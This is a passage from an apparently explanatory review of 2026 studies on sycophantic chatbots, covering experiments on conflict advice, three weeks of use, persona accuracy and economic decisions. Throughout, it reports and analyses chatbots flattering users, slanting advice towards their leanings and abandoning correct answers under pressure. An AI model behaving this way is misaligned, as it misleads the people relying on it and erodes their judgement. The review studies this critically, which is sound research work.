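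A later experiment by some of the same researchers did use a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that one conversation with an agreeing chatbot made people no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. These measures differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but the result is a reason to suspect that disapproval produced a good part of the earlier difference.

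The missing comparison also complicates a follow-up on warning labels. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same kind of agreeing chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings don't protect people from the chatbot's influence. But every participant talked to an agreeing chatbot, so the study didn't measure how much influence it had, and there may have been little for the banner to reduce.

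The comparison with a disapproving chatbot is still useful for some decisions, such as whether to ask an agreeable chatbot or a blunt friend for advice. Someone who chooses the chatbot misses the kind of criticism that made participants more willing to apologise. The agreeing chatbot was also realistic for its time, since the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed people at similar rates when Cheng and colleagues gave them the same conversations. The disapproving chatbot found fault with everyone, unlike any product people use. A well-designed chatbot would endorse some users, disagree with others, and often say that it couldn't tell. These experiments can't show how people would respond to such a chatbot.

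### Is a crowd's verdict a fair standard?

Calling the agreeing replies sycophantic assumes that they agreed more than the facts warranted. Cheng and colleagues mostly relied on strangers' judgements to decide this. For the requests for advice, the human answers were top-rated Reddit comments, apart from 39 by professional columnists. For the conflict posts, the researchers treated a single top comment as the consensus.

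Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned this standard in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in Science (July 2026). In passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng points out that highly rated online comments may not reflect real-life conversation, in which people also flatter each other. A friend who heard about the pregnancy announcement in person might well say "You weren't to know". Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic.

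In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and sources of a neutral opinion. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their standard because users often expect a chatbot to be an impartial outsider. They add that the results held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. They leave open whether friends and relatives would agree with the advice-seeker more or less often than strangers do. In response to Meng's point about empathy, they note that they found no effect of tone, but accept that the role of emotional validation still needs to be isolated.

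Reddit users are a reasonable standard for an adviser that people treat as impartial, because they are strangers and have the same one-sided account as the chatbot. Their verdicts can still be wrong. In another of the four imagined conflicts, a wealthy woman gives her cousin's 14-year-old daughter the same designer ring and handbag as her own daughter, and the girl's mother is furious at being outspent. The top comment blamed the woman, but many people would say that she had been generous and a little tactless. If they are right, GPT-4o was right to clear her, and a participant who then felt less need to apologise had not judged badly.

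In the live-chat experiment, nobody independently checked who was in the right. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a good case, then randomly assigned people to an agreeing or disapproving chatbot. The agreeing chatbot must have endorsed some people who were in the wrong, and the disapproving one must have condemned some who weren't. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can shift people's view of a real quarrel by about a point on a seven-point scale, but it doesn't show whether the shift was for the worse.

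*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) offers a way to detect bias towards the user without relying on a crowd. The researchers had models judge the actions and opinions in Reddit posts independently, then compared these verdicts with the same models' direct replies to the writers. The two differed significantly for every model. The replies tended to soften or withhold criticism and to be more agreeable or non-committal. The independent verdict may also be mistaken, and some of the softening may be ordinary tact. But if a model judges that someone was in the wrong and then gives that person a vague answer, it has withheld the judgement they asked for, whether or not Reddit users would agree with it.

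## Three weeks of advice from an agreeing chatbot

The experiments in Science compared endorsement only with disapproval and ended after one conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (May 2026), Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one and followed some of its users for three weeks. They ran five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States and preregistered their main predictions and analyses.

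### How the chatbots differed

All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers told the agreeing one to support the user's views. For the neutral one, GPT-4o first answered with no instruction about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any validating or affirming language. Two of the studies also used a challenging chatbot. It had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user tells the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

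The researchers gave both chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so they did not ask the agreeing one to be warmer. But the second pass may have removed emotional validation as well as endorsement from the neutral chatbot's replies, so a difference in either could explain why people responded better to the agreeing chatbot.

### Feeling supported and being informed

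In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and the others rated the same four for a conversation with an AI chatbot. In the second study, 391 other people discussed their situation with either the agreeing or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they had received.

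The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If d is 0, a person picked at random from one group will outscore a person picked at random from the other about half the time. At 0.2, a person from the group with the higher average will do so about 56% of the time, and at 0.54 about 65%.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (d) | Rated higher for the agreeing chatbot than for the neutral one (d) |
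|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity on next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The agreeing chatbot was therefore better at giving the kinds of support people mainly want from friends and family, but not detectably better at informing users. The esteem support figure is partly a check that the chatbots behaved as intended, because the definition of esteem support includes "validation".

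With 391 people, the margin of error on the informational result is about 0.2 either way, so one chatbot may have had a small advantage. The ratings also measure only how informative people found the advice. In their later three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed the advice itself and found that the agreeing chatbot's advice was less prosocial and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice. If that was also true in the second study, people received different information and rated it about the same. Someone who hears only how to protect their own Christmas can't know that another chatbot would have brought up the sister's side.

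In the third study, 592 people each named a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult, discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The estimates were slightly larger among people who had named a friend or relative than in the whole sample.

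These are small effects on expectations, and nobody went on to have the conversation. Feeling that one has talked enough can also be a good sign, because a useful talk leaves less to discuss. But people could miss out if the friend they didn't call would have disagreed with them.

### Twelve conversations and what they changed

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without AI. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the topics so that endorsement could do harm. In each, the user was considering or had already done something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. About 84% of people in the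 chatbot groups completed all 12.

After each conversation, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt more understood than those who had talked to the neutral one. They also found the conversation more helpful, felt better afterwards and reported a stronger intention to act on the advice. Of these measures, only feeling understood increased over the three weeks, and it increased faster with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one.

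The table shows how people differed outside the conversations.

| Outcome | Agreeing compared with neutral chatbot | Size (d) | One of the main outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | −0.08 | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference | 0.01 | Yes |
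| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference | 0.06 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 lower | No |
| Time spent with others | No detectable difference | −0.03 | No |

The two differences are small. A drop from 5.70 to 5.51 is equivalent to about one person in five answering a point lower and everyone else answering the same. Both groups were still fairly satisfied with their social lives. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result is weaker evidence than a main outcome would be.

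Intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one's own views may be wrong, bears most directly on judgement. In research on human relationships, people who feel understood tend to be humbler about their views, much as Carl Rogers would have expected. Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot didn't make people humbler, although they felt understood. It didn't make them less humble either, which is the more common worry. However, people may be poor judges of their own humility, and a survey would miss overconfidence they hadn't noticed.

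Ibrahim and colleagues write that users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from the agreeing chatbot as from friends and family. The study supports "nearly as likely" better than "became". People were asked about "an AI chatbot" in general before the study and about the chatbot they had been using afterwards, so the two answers don't measure a change. The difference between the agreeing and neutral groups also appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a quick preference for a pleasant chatbot than a dependence that builds over weeks.

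It is also unclear which chatbot accounts for the difference in satisfaction. The agreeing one may have made friends and relatives seem disappointing, or the neutral one may have made them seem better by comparison. The group without AI could have helped show which, but it completed only the first and last surveys, and the researchers tracked satisfaction and preferred advisers in surveys during the three weeks.

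Small effects can matter if they reach enough people, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions use these systems. They add that the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. But a study that can barely detect an effect of 0.2 in everyone will usually miss differences between subgroups, so the effects may still be larger in some of these groups. Few people take a dubious plan to a chatbot every other day, as participants did, so the average effect in ordinary use may be smaller. On the other hand, many commercial chatbots remember their users, which could make people feel better understood than the ones in the study did.

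### Does feeling understood explain the preference?

Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis to investigate why people were more inclined to consult the agreeing chatbot. They first estimated how much the agreeing chatbot increased people's feeling of being understood. They then estimated how much more inclined people were to consult their chatbot if they felt more understood, whichever chatbot they had. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that may come from feeling understood, which was 0.22 of the 0.37 points, or 59%.

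The evidence for the second step is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not the feeling of being understood. Someone who already liked talking to chatbots might both feel understood by one and want to use it again. In the analysis, this would look like the feeling causing the preference. The same method attributed 59% of the effect to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards, which adds up to 141%. The three explanations overlap, since people who feel understood by an adviser tend to find it helpful too, so the percentages don't show how much each one contributes.

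People who used the agreeing chatbot were not detectably more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, so greater certainty probably doesn't explain why they were drawn to it.

A second mediation analysis tested a possible explanation for the lower satisfaction with social contact. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the agreeing group, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The paper's interpretation is that a chatbot that is effortlessly understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

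That may be right, but the gap combines two ratings, and the agreeing chatbot narrowed it mostly by raising the rating for AI. People who feel well understood by their friends are likely to be more satisfied with their social lives, so the rating for humans could account for most of the link between the gap and satisfaction. On its own, the rating for AI did not explain the drop in satisfaction, which adds to the doubt. A better test would vary understanding directly. One chatbot could restate people's situations accurately without taking a side, and another could endorse their views while showing little understanding of the details. If the first also made friends seem less satisfying, endorsement would not be the main problem.

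### Blame and the other person's perspective

A simpler reason why an agreeing chatbot might harm people's social lives is that someone who complains about a friend and hears that they are right may think worse of the friend. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this idea in the preregistered single-conversation experiment mentioned in the previous section, which had 1,099 participants. They found no more blame and no less perspective-taking with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one.

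A study of this size would usually detect an effect of about 0.2, though it could miss a smaller one. Users of the neutral chatbot did not detectably understand the other person better than people who had only heard agreement. This is more surprising because the researchers designed the neutral chatbot to present several perspectives.

The three-week study gives another reason to doubt that the agreeing chatbot caused the whole difference in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues. People who used the agreeing chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people who used the neutral one. Without the neutral chatbot for comparison, the agreeing one would have seemed to make people overconfident.

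Even so, an agreeing chatbot could affect what people do without changing whom they blame. Its users were more inclined to follow its advice, and the advice was more self-focused. After 12 such conversations, a person might be slightly more willing to cancel on a friend without thinking any differently of them, and measures of blame and perspective-taking would not detect this.

### Which chatbot people chose

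In the fifth study, 500 people described a situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three chatbots, which were presented in random order and labelled only "Model A", "Model B" and "Model C". They then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The agreeing chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, well above the 33.3% expected by chance.

People who chose the agreeing chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People in all three groups cited useful advice about equally often, so those who chose the agreeing chatbot didn't think they were giving up good advice to get a pleasant conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues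 therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that people chose it for how it made them feel and "not for the quality of its advice".

Participants also chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, before they could find out how the advice worked in practice. More importantly, none of the chatbots was both warm and independent. Someone who wanted an adviser to recognise their hurt and then say frankly that blocking their sister was a mistake had to choose between one that agreed, one that withheld affirmation and one that looked for flaws. Many may have picked the agreeing chatbot because it was the only one that comforted them.

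Having a choice may affect how well AI support works. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a person, and then exchanged messages with one or the other for five minutes. The chatbot and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic, which did not mention agreement. The chatbot's support was better only when people had chosen it, but talking to it shifted their preferences even when they had not. So people may warm to a chatbot that merely seems supportive, although one with these instructions may well agree with them too.

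### Accuracy and approval in everyday tasks

Personal problems rarely have an answer that researchers can check, so it is hard to tell whether people who like an agreeing adviser are accepting worse advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tried to connect users' approval with the quality of the advice. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement but remained respectful, one agreed gently while still raising concerns, and one agreed even at the expense of the facts. The fourth was the default model, with no persona instructions.

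The researchers first tested the personas on standard benchmarks. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week, with one of the personas, and 198 others used one to get feedback on two emails they had written.

| Measure | Accuracy first | Default | Mildly agreeing | Strongly agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general-knowledge questions, no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
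| Correct after a simulated user repeatedly pressed for another answer | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Policy discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Policy discussions that lowered the person's confidence | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Improvement in the emails (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

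The four personas had about the same knowledge, but they differed greatly in how long they kept giving correct answers. Users were least satisfied with the accuracy-first persona, although it was the most reliable. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeing persona, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default model.

These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy scores come from benchmark questions the participants never saw, while the ratings come from discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions varied warmth and agreement together. The accuracy-first persona may have lost points for sounding cold, disagreeing, or both. The studies by Ibrahim and colleagues are better designed in this respect because their chatbots at least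 shared instructions on tone.

The effects on what people thought and wrote were much smaller than the differences in approval. Opinions changed about equally often with each persona. Confidence fell more often after discussions with the accuracy-first persona than with the default model, but the overall comparison between personas was just short of significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Even with the strongly agreeing persona, people lost confidence in 10% of discussions. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether losing confidence made anyone better calibrated.

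People added about 15 words to their drafts after feedback from the accuracy-first persona and about 7 after feedback from the mildly agreeing one. The final emails were about equally good, according to an AI grader that used the scoring guide from an English-language test and wasn't told which persona had helped. This is only weak evidence that flattering feedback is harmless, because writing to complain about the wrong headphones or a noisy neighbour is easy for most adults, and even the best group gained only a third of a point.

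People also rated the default model about as highly as the two agreeing personas, although it held on to correct answers more often. In the experiment on economic decisions described next, demand for a model fell when it became more sycophantic. These results suggest that some of the people who picked the agreeing chatbot in Ibrahim's fifth study might have been just as happy with an ordinary one. The neutral chatbot in that study was a standard model from which the researchers had removed the affirming language, and the unaltered model wasn't an option.

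## Thirty economic decisions made with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one and with no chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from 30 that economists often study, such as how to split savings between a bank account and shares, or how much money to share with a stranger. They had about 10,000 conversations with the chatbots. The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever people were already inclined to do, yet people with opposite inclinations made more similar choices after talking to it.

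### One participant and one decision

One of the 30 tasks is a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another person who has no say. The participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double whatever the participant sends, but there is a 10% chance that the stranger gets nothing. Each dollar sent is therefore worth $1.80 to the stranger on average.

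After two comprehension questions, the participant records an initial leaning by picking one of two buttons, "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". A computer then randomly assigns them to one of three conditions. In the first, they go straight to the final choice. In the second, they talk to the baseline chatbot, which is instructed to be friendly and brief. In the third, they talk to a chatbot with the same instructions plus one sentence telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". About half of the conversations used GPT-4o and the rest the newer GPT-5.2.

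Each chat opened with a ready-made message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit the message, but about 86% of the time they didn't. The chat lasted between two and a half and four minutes, with four or five messages from each side. Participants then chose an amount, said how certain they were that it was right for them, and guessed what other people had chosen.

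The computer reassigned participants to a condition for each task, so everyone faced three or four decisions in each condition. At the end it picked one of the ten decisions to count. Twenty-four of the 30 tasks had real consequences, usually a few dollars, and the other six were hypothetical.

Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity send $2.00 on average and people who lean the other way send $1.00. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $1.10, the gap has shrunk from $1.00 to $0.80, which is convergence. If they are $2.10 and $0.90, the gap has grown to $1.20, which is divergence. When the two groups are the same size, the overall average is $1.50 in all three cases, so a researcher who looked only at that average would find no effect.

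### How the chatbots favoured the user's side

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as "the task can feel a little boring" as a reason to take on less work. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read each conversation and marked which of these the chatbot raised. On average, 62% of the considerations that the baseline chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. In a sample of conversations, the AI rater agreed with human raters on 79% of the considerations, and the human raters agreed with each other on 73%.

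The main measure captures one-sided informational support, and the researchers rated endorsement separately. A consideration can favour the user's side and still be true and useful. For example, a chatbot that mentions only the good pay to someone who wants more work has told them nothing false, but it has left out that the work is boring.

Two published conversations illustrate the difference. In both, the participant was one of three people who each had $3 and secretly decided how much to put into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and divided equally. Both participants leaned towards contributing little. The baseline chatbot told one of them that each dollar contributed would bring back only 40 cents, but it also pointed out that the group as a whole would gain and suggested a compromise of 40–50%. This participant put in $1.61. The other participant put in nothing,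 after the more sycophantic chatbot advised them to trust their past experience of ungenerous people and never mentioned the gain to the group. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so only the averages can show whether the contrast is typical.

### What changed

The table shows how decisions made after a chat differed from those made without one. All differences are in standard deviations, which lets the researchers combine tasks measured in dollars, percentages and hours.

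| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | 0.22 smaller | 0.03 smaller (not significant) |
| Error on tasks with a correct answer | 0.12 smaller | 0.10 smaller |
| Certainty on tasks with a correct answer | 0.16 higher | 0.17 higher |
| Certainty on other tasks | 0.13 higher | 0.20 higher |
| Gap between opposite-leaning groups in how sure they were of the direction they had favoured | 0.07 smaller | 0.12 larger |

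Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. Both groups moved towards each other by about the same amount. The estimated effect was towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was at least marginally significant in only ten. The only task with marginally significant divergence was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

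The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap, while the more sycophantic one left it roughly where it would have been without a chatbot. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared the chatbots only with each other, they might have concluded that sycophancy drives people towards extremes.

The more sycophantic chatbot made people surer that the direction they had first favoured was right, although it produced no divergence in what they chose. For example, someone who leaned towards keeping the $3 might send the same 50 cents after a flattering chat as they would have sent alone, but with fewer doubts.

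The underlying model also mattered. With the baseline instructions, GPT-5.2 brought choices together by 0.24 standard deviations and GPT-4o by 0.18, a difference that could be chance. With the sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o still brought them together by 0.09 but GPT-5.2 no longer did, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. A more capable model may be better at slanting its advice when told to.

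Part of the main result depends on three tasks with only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating will cooperate without a chat, so almost any change a chat produces, even a careless one, brings the groups closer. When the researchers replaced the choices in these tasks with people's certainty about them, the overall convergence, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, fell from 0.21 to 0.13 but remained statistically significant.

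### Better answers and surer people

Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and they show how convergence can be an improvement. In one, 100 people have estimated the weight of a bucket of sand. Ann has heard from 25 of them and reports an average of 30 pounds. Bob has heard from the other 75 and reports an average of 70. The participant must calculate the average of all 100 estimates, which is 60. Some people tend to answer close to Bob's figure and others close to the middle of the range. A chatbot that explains how to weight the two reports will move both groups towards 60, so their answers converge because more of them are correct.

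The baseline chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Someone who had used it would be closer to the truth on one of these questions than someone who hadn't about 53% of the time. It is doubtful that the more sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy even slightly, because the estimated gain fell from 0.10 to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. People were still at least as certain after talking to it.

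The rise in certainty is weak evidence that people had learned something, especially on the 23 tasks without a correct answer, though Conlon and Schwardmann treat it as a further sign of learning. Certainty on those tasks rose most after the more sycophantic chats, in which the chatbot stated fewer facts, so reassurance explains this pattern better than information does.

Certainty can also rise when the information is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people answered difficult questions on which the researchers had ensured that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but their confidence nearly doubled. In the study of thirty economic decisions, the fall in errors is therefore much better evidence of learning than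 the rise in certainty, and neither shows whether participants became better calibrated.

### What 249 researchers expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described their design to 249 researchers, recruited through the mailing lists of professional groups in experimental economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the baseline chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82.3% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart, and only 10.0% expected convergence as large as Conlon and Schwardmann found. Economists and computer scientists made similar forecasts, as did senior and junior researchers.

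The survey introduced sycophancy before the question about the effect on choices, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that this may have made divergence seem more likely. Respondents might have answered differently if they had simply been asked whether a chatbot would help people with a tax calculation.

Most respondents who predicted convergence seem to have done so for the wrong reason. Nearly three quarters of them expected more sycophancy to produce more convergence, as it would if flattery made people suspicious and led them to reconsider. In the experiment, more sycophancy produced less convergence. Only 2.4% of all respondents predicted both that advice would produce convergence and that sycophancy would weaken it.

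### Evidence that information was the cause

How much people's choices converged depended on what the chatbot told them, as expected if it had its effect by informing them. In the baseline conversations, choices converged more when a larger share of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and when it stated more checkable facts. On tasks with a correct answer, choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. They converged less when the chatbot agreed with or flattered the user more.

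These are correlations, and users partly determine what a chatbot talks about. Someone who already has doubts about a risky investment may ask what could go wrong, read several reasons for caution, and then invest less. To reduce this problem, the researchers also examined the chatbots' replies to the 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task. The slant of these first replies, which participants could not have influenced, also predicted how much choices converged in each task.

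When the researchers entered one-sided considerations, agreement and flattery into the same analysis, one-sided considerations predicted choices best and flattery predicted them least. However, the sycophantic instructions increased all three at once, so the experiment can't show what each does on its own. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at MIT in which researchers plan to vary two of them separately, by shifting an answer towards the user's belief or by wording it more flatteringly.

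Three more minutes to think can't explain the convergence unless the more sycophantic chatbot's slant happened to cancel the benefit of the extra time. People spent just as long with that chatbot, and their choices did not converge. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no link between convergence and either the length of a chat or the number of questions the chatbot asked. The test of length is weaker evidence, because nearly all the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes.

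The researchers found no sign that flattery helps people accept criticism, which would have made some sycophancy worth having. Facts and considerations against the user's leaning were each linked to about the same convergence however many supporting considerations the chatbot had raised. This fits the experiments on people talking to people by Nils and Rimé and by Santoro and colleagues, in which new information worked about as well without warmth or good listening. But the researchers did not randomly vary the mix of praise and criticism within these chats, and participants who disliked the criticism still had to stay for the minimum time.

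### Subtracting the slant

The evidence so far is puzzling. Supporting considerations influenced people at least as much as opposing ones, and the baseline chatbot raised more of them, so we would expect it to have pushed people further in the direction they already favoured.

Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple mathematical model in which two people disagree about the best choice and a chatbot has some independent information about it. The chatbot shifts its advice towards each person's leaning. People who are used to this know roughly how large the shift usually is, so they subtract it. They then combine the corrected advice with their own view, giving more weight to whichever they consider more reliable.

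Suppose two people are deciding how much of $1,000 to invest in shares. Without advice, one would invest $700 and the other $500, a gap of $200. Based on its information, the chatbot would recommend $600, but it shifts its advice by $60 towards each person's view, recommending $660 to the first and $540 to the second. Both expect a shift of $60 and correct for it, so both recover the $600. If they give equal weight to this figure and their own view, they invest $650 and $550. The gap halves to $100, even though each person's advice was slanted towards their own view.

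The table shows what happens when the slant is larger or when people fail to expect it.

| Slant in the advice | Slant that people expect | Advice they hear | Advice after correction | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | – | $700 and $500 | $200 |
| $60 | $60 | $660 and $540 | $600 and $600 | $650 and $550 | $100 |
| $120 | $60 | $720 and $480 | $660 and $540 | $680 and $520 | $160 |
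| $60 | $0 | $660 and $540 | $660 and $540 | $680 and $520 | $160 |
| $180 | $60 | $780 and $420 | $720 and $480 | $710 and $490 | $220 |

In general, the change in the gap is *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap], where *w* is the weight people give to the advice. In the third row of figures this is ½ × [2 × (120 − 60) − 200], or −$40. A slant that people fully expect cancels out, so only unexpected slant misleads them. It widens the gap only if it is more than half the original gap, as in the last row.

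The model fits the main results. The researchers designed the baseline chatbot to resemble ChatGPT, so people who know ChatGPT would expect roughly that much slant in its advice and correct for it. The more sycophantic chatbot slanted its advice more than they expected, so it did less to bring them together.

The model also implies that people who underestimate sycophancy should converge less, and in the baseline condition people who used AI less than once a week did converge less than more frequent users (0.10 compared with 0.26 standard deviations). But frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice. The model predicts the same difference with the more sycophantic chatbot, but there the estimate was 0.03 for both groups. These estimates are too rough to refute the model, but together they support it less than the baseline result alone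 does.

Some people clearly expect slant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who attribute a chatbot's agreeableness to the way companies train it or to the companies' wish to keep customers. But people who know that slant exists may not know how large it is. It is also easier to subtract $60 from a recommendation than to think of a consideration the chatbot never mentioned.

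Other researchers have reached more pessimistic conclusions from similar mathematics. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, assume that users don't know about the bias and so treat an echo of their own opinion as fresh evidence. The most sophisticated simulated user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reasons perfectly, knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. Even so, in conversations of 100 rounds, this user was more likely to become 99% sure of something false if the chatbot was sycophantic in 10–50% of its replies than if it was impartial. When the chatbot was sycophantic more often than that, the user usually noticed and stopped trusting it.

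The chatbot was more dangerous in one respect when it could state only true facts and had to mislead by selecting among them, because a user on guard against sycophancy found selection harder to detect than invention. The baseline chatbot in the economic experiment was also one-sided mainly in what it mentioned.

The two models can both be right, because they describe different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann explain what happens on average after a short chat, while Chandra and colleagues calculate how often a long conversation ends in disaster. In the simulations, too, sophisticated users moved towards the truth on average unless the chatbot was very sycophantic. An average effect of 0.22 standard deviations across thousands of three-minute conversations is not evidence about the few people who talk to a chatbot for weeks and come to believe something dangerous.

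People may also fail to correct for a slant they have no reason to suspect. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference work on a policy question with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip settled which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preferences had nothing to do with theirs, so it wasn't flattering them, and accepting a well-argued suggestion can be reasonable. But the result shows that a hidden slant can strongly influence even experts.

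### Whether the market will produce more sycophancy

If people correct only for the slant they are used to, a sudden increase could still mislead them. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore sent the 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The baseline chatbot was more sycophantic than 73.5% of them, and the more sycophantic chatbot exceeded them all. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

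The chatbot in the experiment was therefore not unusually impartial. But the comparison covers only first replies to short economic questions, and nearly all of the sycophantic failures in the FIGS benchmark came in later replies. Two models that look alike in this comparison could behave very differently by the fifth message. None of the 102 models advised real participants, so the researchers are inferring that similar first replies would lead to similar choices.

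The researchers also looked for signs that users want more sycophancy. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again, knowing that their answer might count. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o was larger, at 0.18 points for usefulness and about 5 percentage points for wanting it again.

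These differences are too small to show that people dislike sycophancy, but they suggest that an already agreeable chatbot gains little by agreeing more. They don't contradict the preference for agreeing chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues found in personal conversations. People may want some support but not care about getting more. They may also want less support from an adviser on tax than from one on a broken friendship.

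Participants most wanted to consult the chatbot on complex tasks and on those with a correct answer, and were less interested in consulting it on moral ones. The baseline chatbot made participants' choices more similar to about the same degree whether or not they had wanted its advice, so they did not seem to seek it out where it would change their minds least.

Companies could have reasons to make their AI flatter users even if users never reward flattery. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), the economists Cheng and Reshidi model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as it advertises. Users in the model are more likely to check answers that surprise them. If this tendency is strong enough, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe, because fewer users will then look for mistakes. The result is theoretical, and Cheng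 and Reshidi don't measure how any company behaves. But it means that weak demand for flattery is not enough to show that the market will limit sycophancy.

### How far the findings reach

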